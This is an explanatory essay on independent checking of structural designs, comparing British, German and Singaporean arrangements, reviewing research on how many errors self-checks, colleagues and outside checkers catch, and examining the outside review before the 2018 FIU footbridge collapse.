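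Some states have moved away from the traditional arrangement. In Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia, the owners of many buildings hire a state-recognised expert themselves. The expert may have the same qualifications and do the same work as a review engineer, but works for a client who can hire someone else next time.

Singapore introduced accredited checkers after the six-storey Hotel New World collapsed in 1986, killing 33 people. Investigators found that the structural calculations had left out the building's own weight. Under the Building Control Act, the developer now appoints an accredited checker, an engineer on a government register who must have no professional or financial interest in the building works. For larger projects, the checker must also belong to an accredited checking organisation. The checker reviews the structural plans and calculations and makes original calculations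 for the key structural elements. Recalculating the load on a single column of the Hotel New World would probably have revealed the missing weight.

The three systems distribute the main powers differently:

| | British main roads, category 3 | Germany, traditional arrangement | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | The designer proposes, the authority accepts | The building authority | The developer, from a register |
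| Who pays | Depends on the contracts | The owner, on an official scale | The developer |
| The checker's own calculations | A separate analysis, with no exchange of calculation sheets | Comparison calculations alongside the designer's | Original calculations for key elements |
| Who can stop the work | The technical approval authority | The building authority | The Commissioner of Building Control |

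In all three systems, a public body has the power to stop the work. The checker supplies the reason, but doesn't have to confront a client who has a construction crew waiting. The public bodies have different interests, however. The British authority acts for the bridge's future owner, which wants a sound structure because it will have to maintain the bridge for decades, but also wants the road open on time and within budget. A German building authority usually has no stake in when an office block opens.

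Germany's traditional arrangement best protects the checker from commercial pressure, but a checker who reads the designer's calculations first may accept the designer's assumptions. Britain has a strict rule on separate analysis, but the designer proposes the checker. Singapore's register and ban on financial interests guard against the worst choices, but a developer can still pick the most accommodating engineer on the register. Being chosen and paid by the client may affect how a checker behaves. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat reported more truthfully once they were paid from a central pool rather than by the factories they audited.

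A country could combine the stronger parts of these systems. A building authority could choose the checker and pay a fixed fee, as in Germany, and withhold the designer's calculations until the checker had finished a separate analysis, as in Britain. The fee would have to cover the full cost of that second analysis, so the arrangement would suit a 60-metre bridge better than a 12-metre one.

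## How many design errors does each kind of check catch?

An outside check is worth its extra cost only if it finds enough mistakes that a colleague would miss. Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to measure catch rates by surveying failures, logging mistakes on building sites, planting errors in calculations and simulating designers on a computer. They have learned a fair amount about which errors a check finds, but very little about how many more an outside checker finds than a colleague.

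### Failures reveal only the errors that got through

In a much-cited survey from ETH Zurich, *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken*, Matousek and Schneider (1976) studied 800 cases of failure. Love (2011) cites it for the finding that gross errors can cause 80 to 90% of failures. Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023) report in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, a review of 216 publications, that many later studies put the share between 60 and 90%. They complain that investigators usually stop once they have found a "design error" and don't ask what led to it, such as a budget with too little money for checking.

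An investigator can also judge, case by case, whether a more careful review would have found the mistake. But the investigator already knows where the mistake is, so it looks easier to find than it was.

A survey of collapses also can't show what share of design mistakes a check catches, because every design mistake behind a collapse is one that the check missed. It can describe only the mistakes that slip through. If designers made 1,000 dangerous mistakes, the survey couldn't distinguish colleagues who caught 900 of them from colleagues who caught 100.

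An American Concrete Institute committee had a similar problem when it surveyed consulting engineers and government agencies in North America about errors in concrete structures. *ACI Survey of Concrete Structure Errors* (Fraczek, 1979) reports 275 cases. In about three-quarters of them, the error was discovered because the structure collapsed (39 cases) or showed cracking, leakage, sagging or other distress (172 cases). Respondents reported only 11 errors found before construction.

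About half of the 275 errors originated in the design, so those 11 would be roughly 8% of the design errors. This figure probably understates the catch rate of design checks, because an engineer answering a questionnaire is more likely to remember a collapse than a wrong load corrected at a desk.

### A log of mistakes on seven building sites

Swedish researchers avoided part of this problem by recording mistakes as people found them, whether or not anything failed. They placed one full-time observer on each of seven medium-sized building projects for four to six months between 1994 and 1996. Josephson and Larsson (2001), in *The Role of Early Detection of Human Errors in Building Projects*, analysed the 2,879 errors recorded. Correcting them cost an estimated $750,000, or 4.4% of production costs over the period, and about a quarter of that was spent on errors caused by faulty design.

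For each error, the study recorded a judgement of whether anyone could have found it sooner. Of the design errors, 44% were judged relatively easy to find earlier, 47% possible to find earlier, and 8% impossible. Among workmanship errors, 40% were judged impossible to find earlier. Practitioners on the projects said that a separate examination of the drawings, or a comparison of different designers' drawings, would have revealed most of the design errors.

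One of the errors was a beam that crossed the middle of a top-floor office in a new building. The architect had drawn the rooms and the structural engineer had placed the beam, neither considering the other's work. Builders had to take down some walls and put up new ones, which cost $950. Laying one computer drawing over the other would have shown the clash for less than $50.

All of these errors had already got past whatever checks the designers did, so the percentages are not catch rates. The 44% shows that those checks missed many easy mistakes, but not how many they caught. The log also covers far more than structural safety. One entry concerns a school that had been given a smoking room its staff didn't want.

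The observers estimated that people on the projects noticed and reported 60 to 90% of all errors. Of these, 21% were only partly corrected and 4% were not corrected at all. If people report 75% of errors and fully correct 75% of those, they fully correct only 56% overall. A checker's catch rate therefore overstates the benefit of the check unless someone makes sure the designer acts on the findings, as British highway authorities do when they refuse to accept a certificate.

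### Planted errors

Researchers can measure a catch rate directly if they know how many errors there are to find. Stewart and Melchers, two engineers in Australia, did this in *Checking Models in Structural Design* (1989). They compared self-checking with independent detailed checking, in which somebody else works through the calculations, and with overview checking, a broader look at whether the design is reasonable.

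The self-checking data came from undergraduate engineering students who reassessed their exam answers. For the other two kinds of check, the researchers surveyed practising engineers. One survey used wind-load calculations for a low-rise frame, with several errors planted in them. The researchers compared the engineers' success at finding each error with its size, its effect on the design and the time spent checking.

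Theorists had already proposed formulas for this. In one early model, which Ren and colleagues describe, the time needed to detect an error follows an exponential distribution. If T is the average time needed, the catch rate after checking for a time t is

c = 1 − e^(−t/T)

If one hour of checking catches half the errors, two hours catch three-quarters, three hours catch seven-eighths, and enough hours catch them all.

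The results from the wind-load survey suggested that the models in the literature were too simple. One probable reason is that errors differ in kind. A checker may notice a misplaced decimal point within minutes, but one who shares the designer's wrong idea about how wind acts on an open-sided building may never notice the mistake. Stewart and Melchers proposed a separate model for each kind of check, taking into account the size of the error, the time spent and the checker's experience. Neither self-checks nor independent checks therefore have a single catch rate.

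They describe their data as limited and their results as preliminary. The comparison between kinds of check is especially weak because the self-checkers were students and the independent checkers were professionals. If the professionals found more errors, that might be due to their experience as much as their independence. The students were also working in an examination, without office software, previous designs to compare with or the risk of being sued by a client.

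At a series of seminars for American structural engineers, the organisers asked people to find as many errors as they could in the same set of structural drawings. The number found varied significantly from person to person, according to STRUCTURE magazine (2014). The organisers then gave out a checklist and repeated the exercise. The magazine presents this as a demonstration of the power of checklists, though some of the benefit may have come from looking a second time.

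This variation matters for any rule that grades checks by the checker's employer. If one engineer finds twice as many errors as a colleague at the same firm, choosing the right person could make more difference than moving the check to another firm. Even a small error can be expensive. The same article describes a contractor who placed two reinforcing bars where the engineer had intended four, and the repair cost the engineer nearly $100,000.

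In interviews for STRUCTURE magazine's *Quick Methods for Finding Errors* (2014), 35 engineers described 67 occasions in their ordinary work when they had noticed something unreasonable in the results of an analysis or design, along with 20 common problems. In 23 of these 87 answers, they had compared two approaches, such as a hand calculation and a computer result. This weakly supports the British rule that a bridge checker must do a separate analysis. The engineers could describe only the errors they had found, so the interviews have the opposite bias to a survey of collapses.

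### Self-checks find absurd answers and miss plausible ones

Researchers can't risk building collapses to test a checking procedure, so some have simulated the designer instead. *Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design* (Stewart, 1992) divides the design of a concrete beam into eleven steps, such as reading a value from a table or calculating a load. At each step, the simulation randomly determines whether the designer makes an error and how large it is. The average error rate is 1.26% for reading a table, 2% for reading a chart and 1.28% for each operation in a calculation, so a calculation with six operations goes wrong about 7.7% of the time.

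The simulated designer also checks for unreasonable results. If the answer falls outside certain limits, the designer repeats the last step. If it still looks wrong, the designer goes back several steps, and then starts again from the beginning. For a ten-metre beam, this self-check had very different effects on different errors:

| Kind of error | Errors per 1,000 designs before the self-check | Errors left after it | Share removed |
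|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 205 | 27 | 87% |
| Reading a chart | 18 | 2 | 88% |
| Reading a value from a table | 50 | 35 | 30% |
| Choosing bars from a table of sizes | 12 | 12 | 1% |
| All errors | 285 | 76 | 73% |

Designers notice a slip in a calculation when it makes the answer ten or a hundred times too large, which it can, but they often miss the error when they read the wrong row of a table, because the number they get is believable.

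The overall figure of 73% is uncertain even within the simulation. Stewart also counts how many designs contained one error, two errors and so on, and those counts imply about 174 errors per 1,000 designs before the self-check, not 285. On that basis, the self-check removes about 55% of errors. The share of designs with no errors rose from 86% to 93%, so the self-check roughly halved the number of flawed designs.

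The self-check also changed the mix of errors, raising the share that were mistakes with tables from 22% to 62%. Anyone who checks the design next has a harder task than the designer did, because the obviously wrong answers are gone. An experiment that plants fresh errors could therefore overstate how many errors checkers would catch in a design that its author had already checked.

Realistic errors that remained after the self-check raised the average failure probability from about 0.09%, the figure for a correct design, to 0.45%. The failure probability was 4.5% for designs with one remaining error and 12% for those with two. The 7% of designs that still contained an error accounted for about four-fifths of the total failure probability.

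Real self-checks are probably worse than the simulated one. Stewart treated errors at different steps, and in repeated attempts at the same step, as independent, which leaves out the main weakness of a self-check, dependence. The simulated designer also rejects any beam whose depth differs from the correct answer by more than 50%, which assumes that the designer roughly knows the answer in advance. The simulation covers slips, such as a wrong sum, but not mistaken decisions, such as choosing an unsuitable combination of loads.

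In earlier work, Stewart and Melchers simulated how engineers calculate design loads, and the results agreed reasonably well with answers collected in a survey. This gives some support to the general approach, though more to its model of how people make errors than to its model of how they find them.

### What a second person adds in simulations

Stewart and Melchers also simulated checks on the design of a steel rafter, a sloping beam that supports the roof of a warehouse. According to Ren and colleagues' summary of the results, checking improved reliability most when its efficiency was between 0.6 and 0.9. One to three checks, usually two, were enough to make a design with errors about as reliable as one without them. Nowak used a different model that included the cost of checking, and found that one or two checks were best.

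In the simpler of the two checking models, the researchers chose the efficiency and then calculated its effect on the structure. A firm can use the range from 0.6 to 0.9 to judge how good its checks need to be, but the range is not a measured catch rate. The number of checks needed also depends on whether a second checker tends to miss the same errors as the first.

The most direct estimate of what a superior's check adds comes from a simulation of a concrete office building in the Netherlands. In *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering*, de Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri (2014) simulated a designer choosing the dimensions and reinforcement of a beam. They assigned each task an error rate based on how much thought it required: about one in 39,000 attempts for a routine calculation, and about one in 50 for a calculation that required reasoning about an unfamiliar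 problem.

They judged the results by the amount of steel in the top of the beam. Without any check, 78% of designs had the right amount. A self-check raised this to 85%, and a superior's check on top of it raised it to 89%. The self-check therefore removed about a third of the flawed designs, and the superior removed about a quarter of those that remained. These are modest catch rates, but the effect on safety was much larger:

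| Failures per 1,000 beams | Single beam | Beam in a frame |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced designer, self-check only | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| Experienced designer, self-check and superior | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Inexperienced designer, self-check only | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Inexperienced designer, self-check and superior | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The superior's check cut the probability of failure by 70 to 80%, although it corrected only about a quarter of the flawed designs, because it eliminated nearly all the designs with dangerously little steel. Most of the errors it missed left the beam with slightly too little steel, or with too much, which wastes money but rarely causes a building to collapse.

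A catch rate that counts every error equally can be a poor guide to safety. One checker might find 90% of the errors in a set of drawings, all of them spelling mistakes and wrong door dimensions. Another might find only 10%, including a missing load that would have caused a collapse. The relevant catch rate for the cost comparison is the share of dangerous errors found.

The simulated superiors apply a very simple check. If the result falls outside a range set as realistic, the designer repeats the process, but after two repetitions the design continues even if the value is still wrong. The benefit of the check follows from the limits the researchers programmed. They took their basic error rates mainly from a method for studying operators, not designers, and halved them to fit design work better. De Haan and colleagues say the failure probabilities are useful only for comparing one design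 process with another.

In the thesis behind the paper, *The design of a human reliability assessment method for structural engineering*, de Haan (2012) estimated that adding a superior's check reduced the failure probability by a factor of 2.4 to 4.0. The figures in the later paper imply a factor of 3.3 to 5.2. Both ranges suggest a large benefit, but neither is precise enough to show whether a particular check is worth its fee.

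Experience made much less difference than the superior's check. It raised the share of designs with the right amount of steel from 89% to 92%, but did not reduce the number with dangerously little steel. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to the design task, which was simple and required little specialist knowledge. Checking may not make up for inexperience on more complex designs, such as suspension bridges.

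A design check also does nothing about mistakes on site. In another simulation that Ren and colleagues describe, Stewart modelled both design and construction. Construction errors caused most of the loss in safety. Design checks worked well, but the engineers' inspections were not enough to deal with construction errors.

### What professional checkers report

Engineers who check designs for a living have far more practical experience than went into any of these simulations, and German review engineers have published some of their cases. In *Practical examples of successful design review*, Brehm, Wetzel and colleagues (2019) call design review the most effective way to remove human errors from the design process. In *Influence of human error on structural reliability*, Brehm, Hertle and Wetzel (2017) assessed how much errors in real designs reduced the calculated reliability.

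They may well be right, but they have a professional interest in the answer. At least two contributors to *Practical Examples of Successful Design Review* gave their affiliation as BVPI, the German association of review engineers, whose members would lose work if governments let firms check their own designs. The evidence also consists of examples. A case in which a review engineer found too little reinforcement proves that review can catch a serious error, but not how many similar errors review engineers missed or whether a colleague in the design firm would have caught this one.

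In Building Engineer's *Structural engineer alerts authority to inadequate steel beam designs*, a British engineer reports finding at least one incorrect design every week among steel beams for small domestic extensions. Some local authorities employ no checking engineers, and some private inspectors check only larger schemes, so the engineer suspects that builders elsewhere are using many incorrect designs.

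One error a week would be alarming if the engineer checks ten designs a week, but less so if the engineer checks two hundred. Either way, low-stakes structures can have plenty of errors. The reason to exempt small buildings from outside checks is therefore that a failure would do limited harm, not that their designs are correct.

The same engineer found that some experienced designers did not know about a 1995 change to a clause in the steel code. A checker who had also learned the old clause would approve the mistake, whichever firm employed them. *Structural design and design checking* reports that the Australian research also identified parts of design codes that practitioners tend to misinterpret. Rewriting a confusing clause could prevent errors that neither a colleague nor an outside firm would reliably catch.

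### The missing comparison

European engineers have argued for years about whether checks inside a firm can replace checks by a third party. *Qualifications and Internal Checks versus Independent Proof of Structural Design* (2017) examines this question and whether better qualifications would make serious errors unlikely. The evidence again comes from the practice of the author, a checking engineer from the Dresden area.

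No published study appears to have given the same designs to in-house and third-party checkers and counted the errors each group found. Ren and colleagues describe research on self-checks, checks by a superior, detailed checks and overview checks, but mention no such comparison. The Eurocodes' step from a check by a colleague to a check by an outside firm therefore rests on professional judgement and on general reasons to expect outsiders to find more errors.

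Existing project records could not easily show which kind of check is better at finding errors. Under the British rules, outside firms check the longest and most complicated bridges, while colleagues check many of the simpler ones. If the outside firms reported twice as many errors per bridge, they might be better at finding errors, or the bridges they check might contain more.

An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could take real designs that their designers had already checked, add known errors of the kinds that usually survive a self-check, and give each design to both a colleague and an outside firm, with the same number of hours to check it. To distinguish a catch rate of 60% from one of 70% with conventional statistical confidence, each group would need about 350 chances to find an error. With ten errors per design, that means at least 35 checkers in each group, and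 probably more, because a careful engineer will tend to do well on all ten. Employing seventy engineers for a week each would be expensive, but it would cost far less than the collapse of one grandstand.

The missing number matters much more for the concert hall than for the farm store. Given the earlier one in a hundred chance of a fatal error and €200 million of harm from a collapse, each extra percentage point on the catch rate is worth €20,000 for the concert hall. An outside check that costs €20,000 more than a colleague's therefore pays for itself if it catches one more of every hundred fatal errors. For the farm store, the same percentage point is worth only €20.

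The difficult cases are those with intermediate consequences. If the collapse of an office building would do €20 million of harm, an outside check at the same extra cost has to raise the catch rate by ten percentage points to be worth the money, and nobody has measured whether it does.

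## Does independence itself help, or only a second look?

A second check can find errors simply because somebody has looked again. Suppose a design contains 100 errors and the first checker misses 30% of them. An equally good second checker whose misses are unrelated to the first checker's will miss 30% of the remaining 30, leaving 9. A second checker with exactly the same blind spots will miss all 30.

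Most pairs of checkers fall somewhere in between. In the early 1980s, Swain and Guttmann wrote a handbook on human error in nuclear power plants for the NRC, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the probability that somebody fails at a task after a failure at the previous one. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, reproduce the formulas from the final edition. Applied to checking, N is the share of errors that the second checker would miss working alone, and the formula gives the share missed among the errors that got past the first checker:

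| Dependence | Formula | Miss rate if N = 0.3 | Errors left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.30 | 9 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.335 | About 10 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.40 | 12 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.65 | 19.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 30 |

Yang and Park point out that all five are versions of one formula. If a is the degree of dependence, the miss rate is a + (1 − a)N, with a equal to 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. The second checker's catch rate on the remaining errors is therefore

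(1 − a) × (1 − N)

High dependence halves what the second checker would otherwise catch, however careful that person is.

A careful but dependent checker can therefore add less than a weaker independent one. Suppose the first checker misses 30 of 100 errors. Working alone, a colleague of that checker would find 80 of the 100, while an outsider would find only 50. If the colleague is highly dependent, meaning strongly inclined to miss the same errors as the first checker, the colleague finds only 12 of the 30 missed errors, because the first checker had already found the other 68. A fully independent outsider finds 15. But if the colleague's dependence is only moderate, the colleague finds about 21 and is the better choice.

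The level of dependence can also determine whether an outside check is worth its price. In the earlier office building example, an outside check was worth its extra cost only if it caught ten percentage points more of the fatal errors than a colleague's check. Suppose a first checker has already missed those errors. Suppose also that the colleague and the outsider would each catch 70% working alone, and that only the colleague is dependent on the first checker. The outsider then catches 3.5 percentage points more than the colleague if the colleague's dependence is low, exactly 10 more if it is moderate, and 35 more if it is high.

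Dependence matters even more when both checkers are good. If each misses 30% of errors, low dependence barely changes how many get past both. If each misses 1%, two independent checkers let through one of every 10,000 errors, while two with low dependence let through about six.

### Where the levels come from

Swain and Guttmann chose the dependence levels by judgement. In the NRC's 1980 draft of the handbook, they called them interim values that gave believable answers. They had rejected an earlier scheme, which put low dependence at about 25%, because the jump from zero was too large. They also doubted that anybody would fully solve the problem. The error rates that go into the formulas are rough too. Bell and Swain's *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (1983) explains that most were extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants.

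Analysts have used the formulas unchanged for more than forty years. In 2021 the NRC published a method that accounts for how a first failure changes the circumstances of the next action, but according to Yang and Park, the alternatives have not replaced the original equations.

Yang and Park have begun to estimate dependence from data, using records of students who operated a simulated nuclear reactor. For one pair of actions, four of twelve students got the first action wrong, and one of those four also got the second wrong, a failure rate of 25%. Yang and Park assume a rate of 0.1% for a person unaffected by earlier mistakes, so they put the dependence at about 25%. Across eight pairs of actions, their estimates ranged from 20% to 100%.

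These figures are preliminary, and each rests on one or two students who failed at both actions. Every listed pair had at least one such student, which probably pushes the estimates up. The figures also describe one person's successive actions, so they bear more on self-checks than on checks by someone else. Swain and Guttmann had already advised analysts to give little or no credit for self-checks.

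Typing offers a closer comparison with two separate people. Some organisations have two typists enter the same data and use a computer to flag any differences. Nakata's *Improving Human Reliability On Checking* cites a finding that 10 to 15% of typing errors survive this procedure, presumably because both typists made the same mistake. That would put their dependence near the handbook's moderate level, even though neither typist needs to see the other's work.

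### Strangers who make the same mistakes

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs.

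Most of the programs were very reliable, and the average one failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 130 of the million inputs. This actually happened on 1,255 inputs, and eight programs failed at once on two of them. Some programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when a computer rounds the numbers. Others had overlooked special cases, such as three points in a straight line.

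The experiment is famous for showing that separately written programs do not fail independently. But its published counts also imply that when one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input only about 1.8% of the time, so a second program would have disagreed with a wrong answer about 98% of the time. The 1.8% figure is roughly 35 times the rate expected under independence, but it is below the handbook's lowest nonzero level of dependence. Students wrote the programs to solve a single problem, so the figure could be quite different for structural calculations, or for AI models that share errors.

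Checkers can miss the same errors without ever meeting because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose 60 of the 100 errors are easy, and any checker misses 10% of them. The other 40 are hard, and any checker misses 60%. Each checker misses 6 easy errors and 24 hard ones, or 30 in total. If two checkers work separately, the expected number of errors left is

60 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 40 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 15

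Although neither checker influenced the other, this is more than the 9 in the simple calculation and the 12 left under the handbook's moderate dependence.

A different method can do better if different errors are hard to find with it. Suppose the second checker still misses 30 of the 100 errors, but 26 are from the easy group and 4 from the hard group. Together, the two checks miss only about 5 errors, fewer than if all errors were equally hard and the checkers were fully independent. A checker who reads the designer's calculations and one who starts again from the drawings may complement each other in this way.

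### Fourteen engineers design the same roof

Separate analyses of the same problem can differ widely. In a Swedish experiment reported in *Konceptuell design av bärande system*, Fröderberg (2015) asked practising engineers to propose a steel roof truss for an indoor arena with a 68-metre span. They had a week and were paid for up to eight hours of work. Fourteen completed the task, and their estimates of the steel needed for the truss ranged from 20 to 50 tonnes.

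The loads at the supports were very similar, so the engineers mostly agreed on what the roof had to carry. Fröderberg attributes the difference in weight more to inefficient arrangements of the diagonal members and, in some designs, to steel that was far from fully used. Some of the engineers had never designed this kind of truss and had reason to be cautious. A 50-tonne truss may be safe, so we can infer little from the range of weights about how many designs were dangerous. But someone who only read the calculations for that truss might have found no mistake, while a second design at 20 tonnes would have led them to ask why the first was so much heavier.

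Most of the engineers made the truss about 5.7 metres deep, as the architect's drawing suggested, so comparing their designs would not have exposed the choice. A common rule of thumb would have given 6.8 metres, and a deeper truss generally needs less steel. Fröderberg links this choice to the software, since all the engineers used the same type of program, which needs a fixed geometry before it can calculate anything. When they sketched a timber alternative by hand, they moved well away from the architect's dimensions. The drawing influenced all of them, just as a mistake in the approval in principle for a British bridge could influence both its designer and its checker.

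In a companion task, sixteen engineers calculated the loads in a five-storey concrete building. The highest answer for the same column was three times the lowest, according to *Uncertainty caused variability in preliminary structural design of buildings*. Fröderberg judged that about half of the engineers had used an unsuitable model, which ignored how much the columns and foundations would give under load. If the designer had used that model, a checker picked at random from the other fifteen engineers would have had a nearly even chance of using it too. A separate analysis helps against such a common misconception only if the checker doesn't share it.

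Many of the engineers told Fröderberg that nobody reviewed their calculations, although somebody almost always reviewed the drawings. He concluded that the industry needs some form of external review, because otherwise an office can repeat the same mistake until it becomes normal practice there. This is a good reason to prefer an outside checker to a colleague, but the experiment did not test whether outside checkers would have caught the mistakes.

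### Fresh checks and primed checks

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In a fresh check, the second nurse reads the prescription, identifies the drug and works out the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse asks the second to confirm that the syringe contains five milligrams of morphine. The second nurse now expects to see five milligrams and may read the label that way even if it gives a different dose.

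A 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking medicines led to fewer errors or less harm than a single check. Of three good-quality studies, one found a significant reduction in errors, one found no association, and the third measured only how often staff carried out the checks.

Hospitals seldom carry out independent checks. *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, an overview by the consultancy Human Reliability, describes a 2021 study of children in hospital by Westbrook and colleagues. Nurses followed the double-checking rule more than 90% of the time, but only 1% of the medicines received a truly independent second check. Where the rule applied, the study found no significant association between double-checking and errors. The study included too few independent checks to show whether they work, so this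 result is not evidence against them.

Nurses who chose to double-check a medicine when no rule required it made slightly fewer errors. This may be because people check more carefully when they have a reason to, but nurses who ask for an optional check may also be more careful in general.

Some mandatory checks are cursory. The overview describes a "goldfish check", a term its author heard from nurses while observing hospital wards as a researcher. The second nurse looked at a bag of clear fluid from so far away that they could confirm only that it contained no goldfish.

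Changing the question can make a check fresher without changing the checker. Nakata argues that people tend to answer yes to the questions on a checklist because the answer is nearly always yes. He suggests asking for information the checker cannot guess. For example, the checker would measure how bright a light is instead of confirming that it is on. A bridge checker could be asked for the maximum bending moment in the deck instead of whether the designer's figure of 20,000 kilonewton-metres is right. This takes longer, but two colleagues at the same firm can do it. The British ban on exchanging calculation sheets has a similar effect.

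### Independence from the client

A checker can find a problem and still leave it out of the report. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), a randomised trial with 473 factories in Gujarat. The state already required outside auditors to measure these factories' pollution, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

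The researchers changed several things at once for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some of the factories, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, when in fact 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories also reduced their pollution, probably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

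Auditors under the old system already worked for separate firms, and that had not been enough to make their reports honest. However, the changes were introduced together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Central payment removed the auditors' reason to please the factory, and repeat measurements made a false report risky. A building authority that paid its checkers from a central fund but never rechecked their work could not expect the same improvement.

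Rechecking is also harder for a structural design than for a chimney. A technician can measure the smoke again within weeks, but an error that a design checker missed may stay hidden for decades. To assess the checker's work, the authority would have to pay for another analysis or plant errors in the design beforehand. The trial also mainly tested whether auditors honestly reported what they could measure, so it provides little evidence about whether a better-paid or more independent engineer would notice a missing load.

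### When people rely on the next check

Another person's check can also make people less careful. A designer may skip a tedious calculation because the checker will do it, while the checker assumes that a good designer has already done it.

A 2023 review by McMullan and colleagues, summarised in Human Reliability's overview, covered nine studies of two-person checks outside healthcare and found no evidence that two people detected errors better than one. In three studies of chemical manufacturing, people working in pairs checked the automated systems less often than people working alone, and detected fewer failures. Two aviation studies found no significant difference. In proofreading and visual search tasks, pairs sometimes found more surface errors, while individuals found more errors that depended on context.

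One explanation is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the task. But the studies were small and most participants were students, so they may have missed a real benefit from the second person. They also tested people sharing a task, not designers who know another firm will check their finished work. They show that extra people can reduce care, but not how much less careful a bridge designer becomes.

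Checkers can also become complacent because the people they check are usually right. In the NRC's 1980 draft, Swain and Guttmann considered a supervisor who tells an operator to reopen a valve. They estimated that the operator would fail to do it about once in a thousand times, and that in 90% of those cases the supervisor would still believe the valve was open, because operators follow such instructions so reliably that supervisors seldom check. These figures are judgements, but the difficulty is real for anyone who checks good work, since nearly every careful check will seem to have been unnecessary.

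Adding more checkers may not solve this. Human Reliability repeats a story about a plant that kept adding checks to a procedure that kept going wrong, until seven people were checking the same thing. They checked it together, and each could assume that somebody else was looking properly.

For a designer who relies on a later check, it is possible to calculate how much extra carelessness would cancel out its benefit. If the check catches a share c of the errors, then it makes the finished design worse only if the designer makes more than

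1 / (1 − c)

times as many errors as before. A check that catches 60% of errors therefore still helps unless the designer makes more than two and a half times as many. Even a rather lazy designer is unlikely to get that much worse. But if the check is a formality that catches only 10%, an increase of about 11% in the designer's errors is enough to cancel its benefit.

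## Why have structures failed after an outside check?

On 15 March 2018, a half-built footbridge at Florida International University (FIU) in Miami fell onto a busy road and killed six people. A separate engineering firm had reviewed the design and certified that it complied with the rules. The official account, the NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), is unusually detailed about what that firm did for its fee. (The NTSB is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents.)

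The university hired a contractor, MCM, to design and build the bridge. MCM gave the design work to FIGG Bridge Engineers, and FIGG hired the reviewer, Louis Berger. Another firm, Bolton, Perez and Associates, inspected the construction for the university. The Florida Department of Transportation (FDOT), which controlled the road, supervised the project but left its daily management to the university, which had no professional engineers on its staff.

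### A joint with too little steel

The bridge was a truss, a frame of sloping and vertical members between a walkway and a roof. Most truss bridges are steel and have a frame along each side. This one had a single row of concrete members down the middle, and the NTSB found no other design like it. If one member or joint failed, nothing else could carry its load, although FIGG believed otherwise.

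The joint that failed was at the north end of the 53-metre main span, where the last diagonal met the deck. The diagonal sloped at about 32 degrees, so it pushed sideways about 1.6 times as hard as it pressed down. The sideways push tended to slide its foot off the end of the deck. Builders had cast the deck first and the diagonals on top of it later, so the joint relied mainly on friction and on the steel bars that crossed it. FIGG calculated its strength as

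V = 0.9 × μ × (A × f + P)

Here μ is a friction factor, A is the area of steel crossing the joint, f is the strength of that steel, and P is the force pressing the two surfaces together. FIGG used a μ of 1, so the steel had to resist any sideways push beyond P.

FIGG underestimated the push on the joint and overestimated the joint's strength. Its design figure for the push was under 1,000 kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force), while four models that federal engineers built after the collapse all gave about 1,800. FIGG also overestimated P. It multiplied the structure's weight by 1.25, as designers normally do to be cautious, but here the weight strengthened the joint by pressing it together, so the cautious factor would have been 0.9. FIGG put 4.8 square inches of steel across the joint and, on the corrected figures, needed about 13 square inches more.

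One of FIGG's computer models had calculated a push of about 2,000 kips at this joint. FIGG's designers used lower results from other models, and the NTSB could not determine why.

### A review for $61,000

Florida had strict rules on outside review. The reviewer could have no other involvement in the project, needed a state qualification for complex concrete bridges, and had to verify the design using different programs and processes from the designer's. The last requirement resembles the British rule on separate analysis, and the bridge's 53-metre span would have put it in the top British category too.

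FIGG had planned to have another of its own offices do the review. In June 2016, FDOT told FIGG that it needed a separate firm, a cost FIGG had not included in its price. Louis Berger offered to do the review for $110,000 in ten weeks. Two other firms bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger warned that a lower fee might mean less effort, but the next day it agreed to do the same work for $61,000 in seven weeks.

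The reviewer used different software, as the rules required, and modelled the finished bridge as a single structure. He did not check the joints or model the stages of construction, including the one in which the bridge fell, when the main span stood alone on two piers. He later told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that he and FIGG had not agreed on the budget and time for it. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reduced the scope in the contract.

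FDOT's manual called for a comprehensive review but did not specifically mention joints, and the NTSB concluded that an explicit requirement might have prevented the collapse. The NTSB wrote in its summary that no specific guidelines called for reviewers to include the construction stages, but wrote in its analysis that two sets of design rules did.

For this joint, leaving out the construction stages probably mattered less than leaving out the joint itself. FIGG's 2,000-kip result came from a model of the finished bridge, and the reviewer had modelled the finished bridge too. He could probably have found the mistake by comparing the force his model gave for the diagonal with the strength of the joint.

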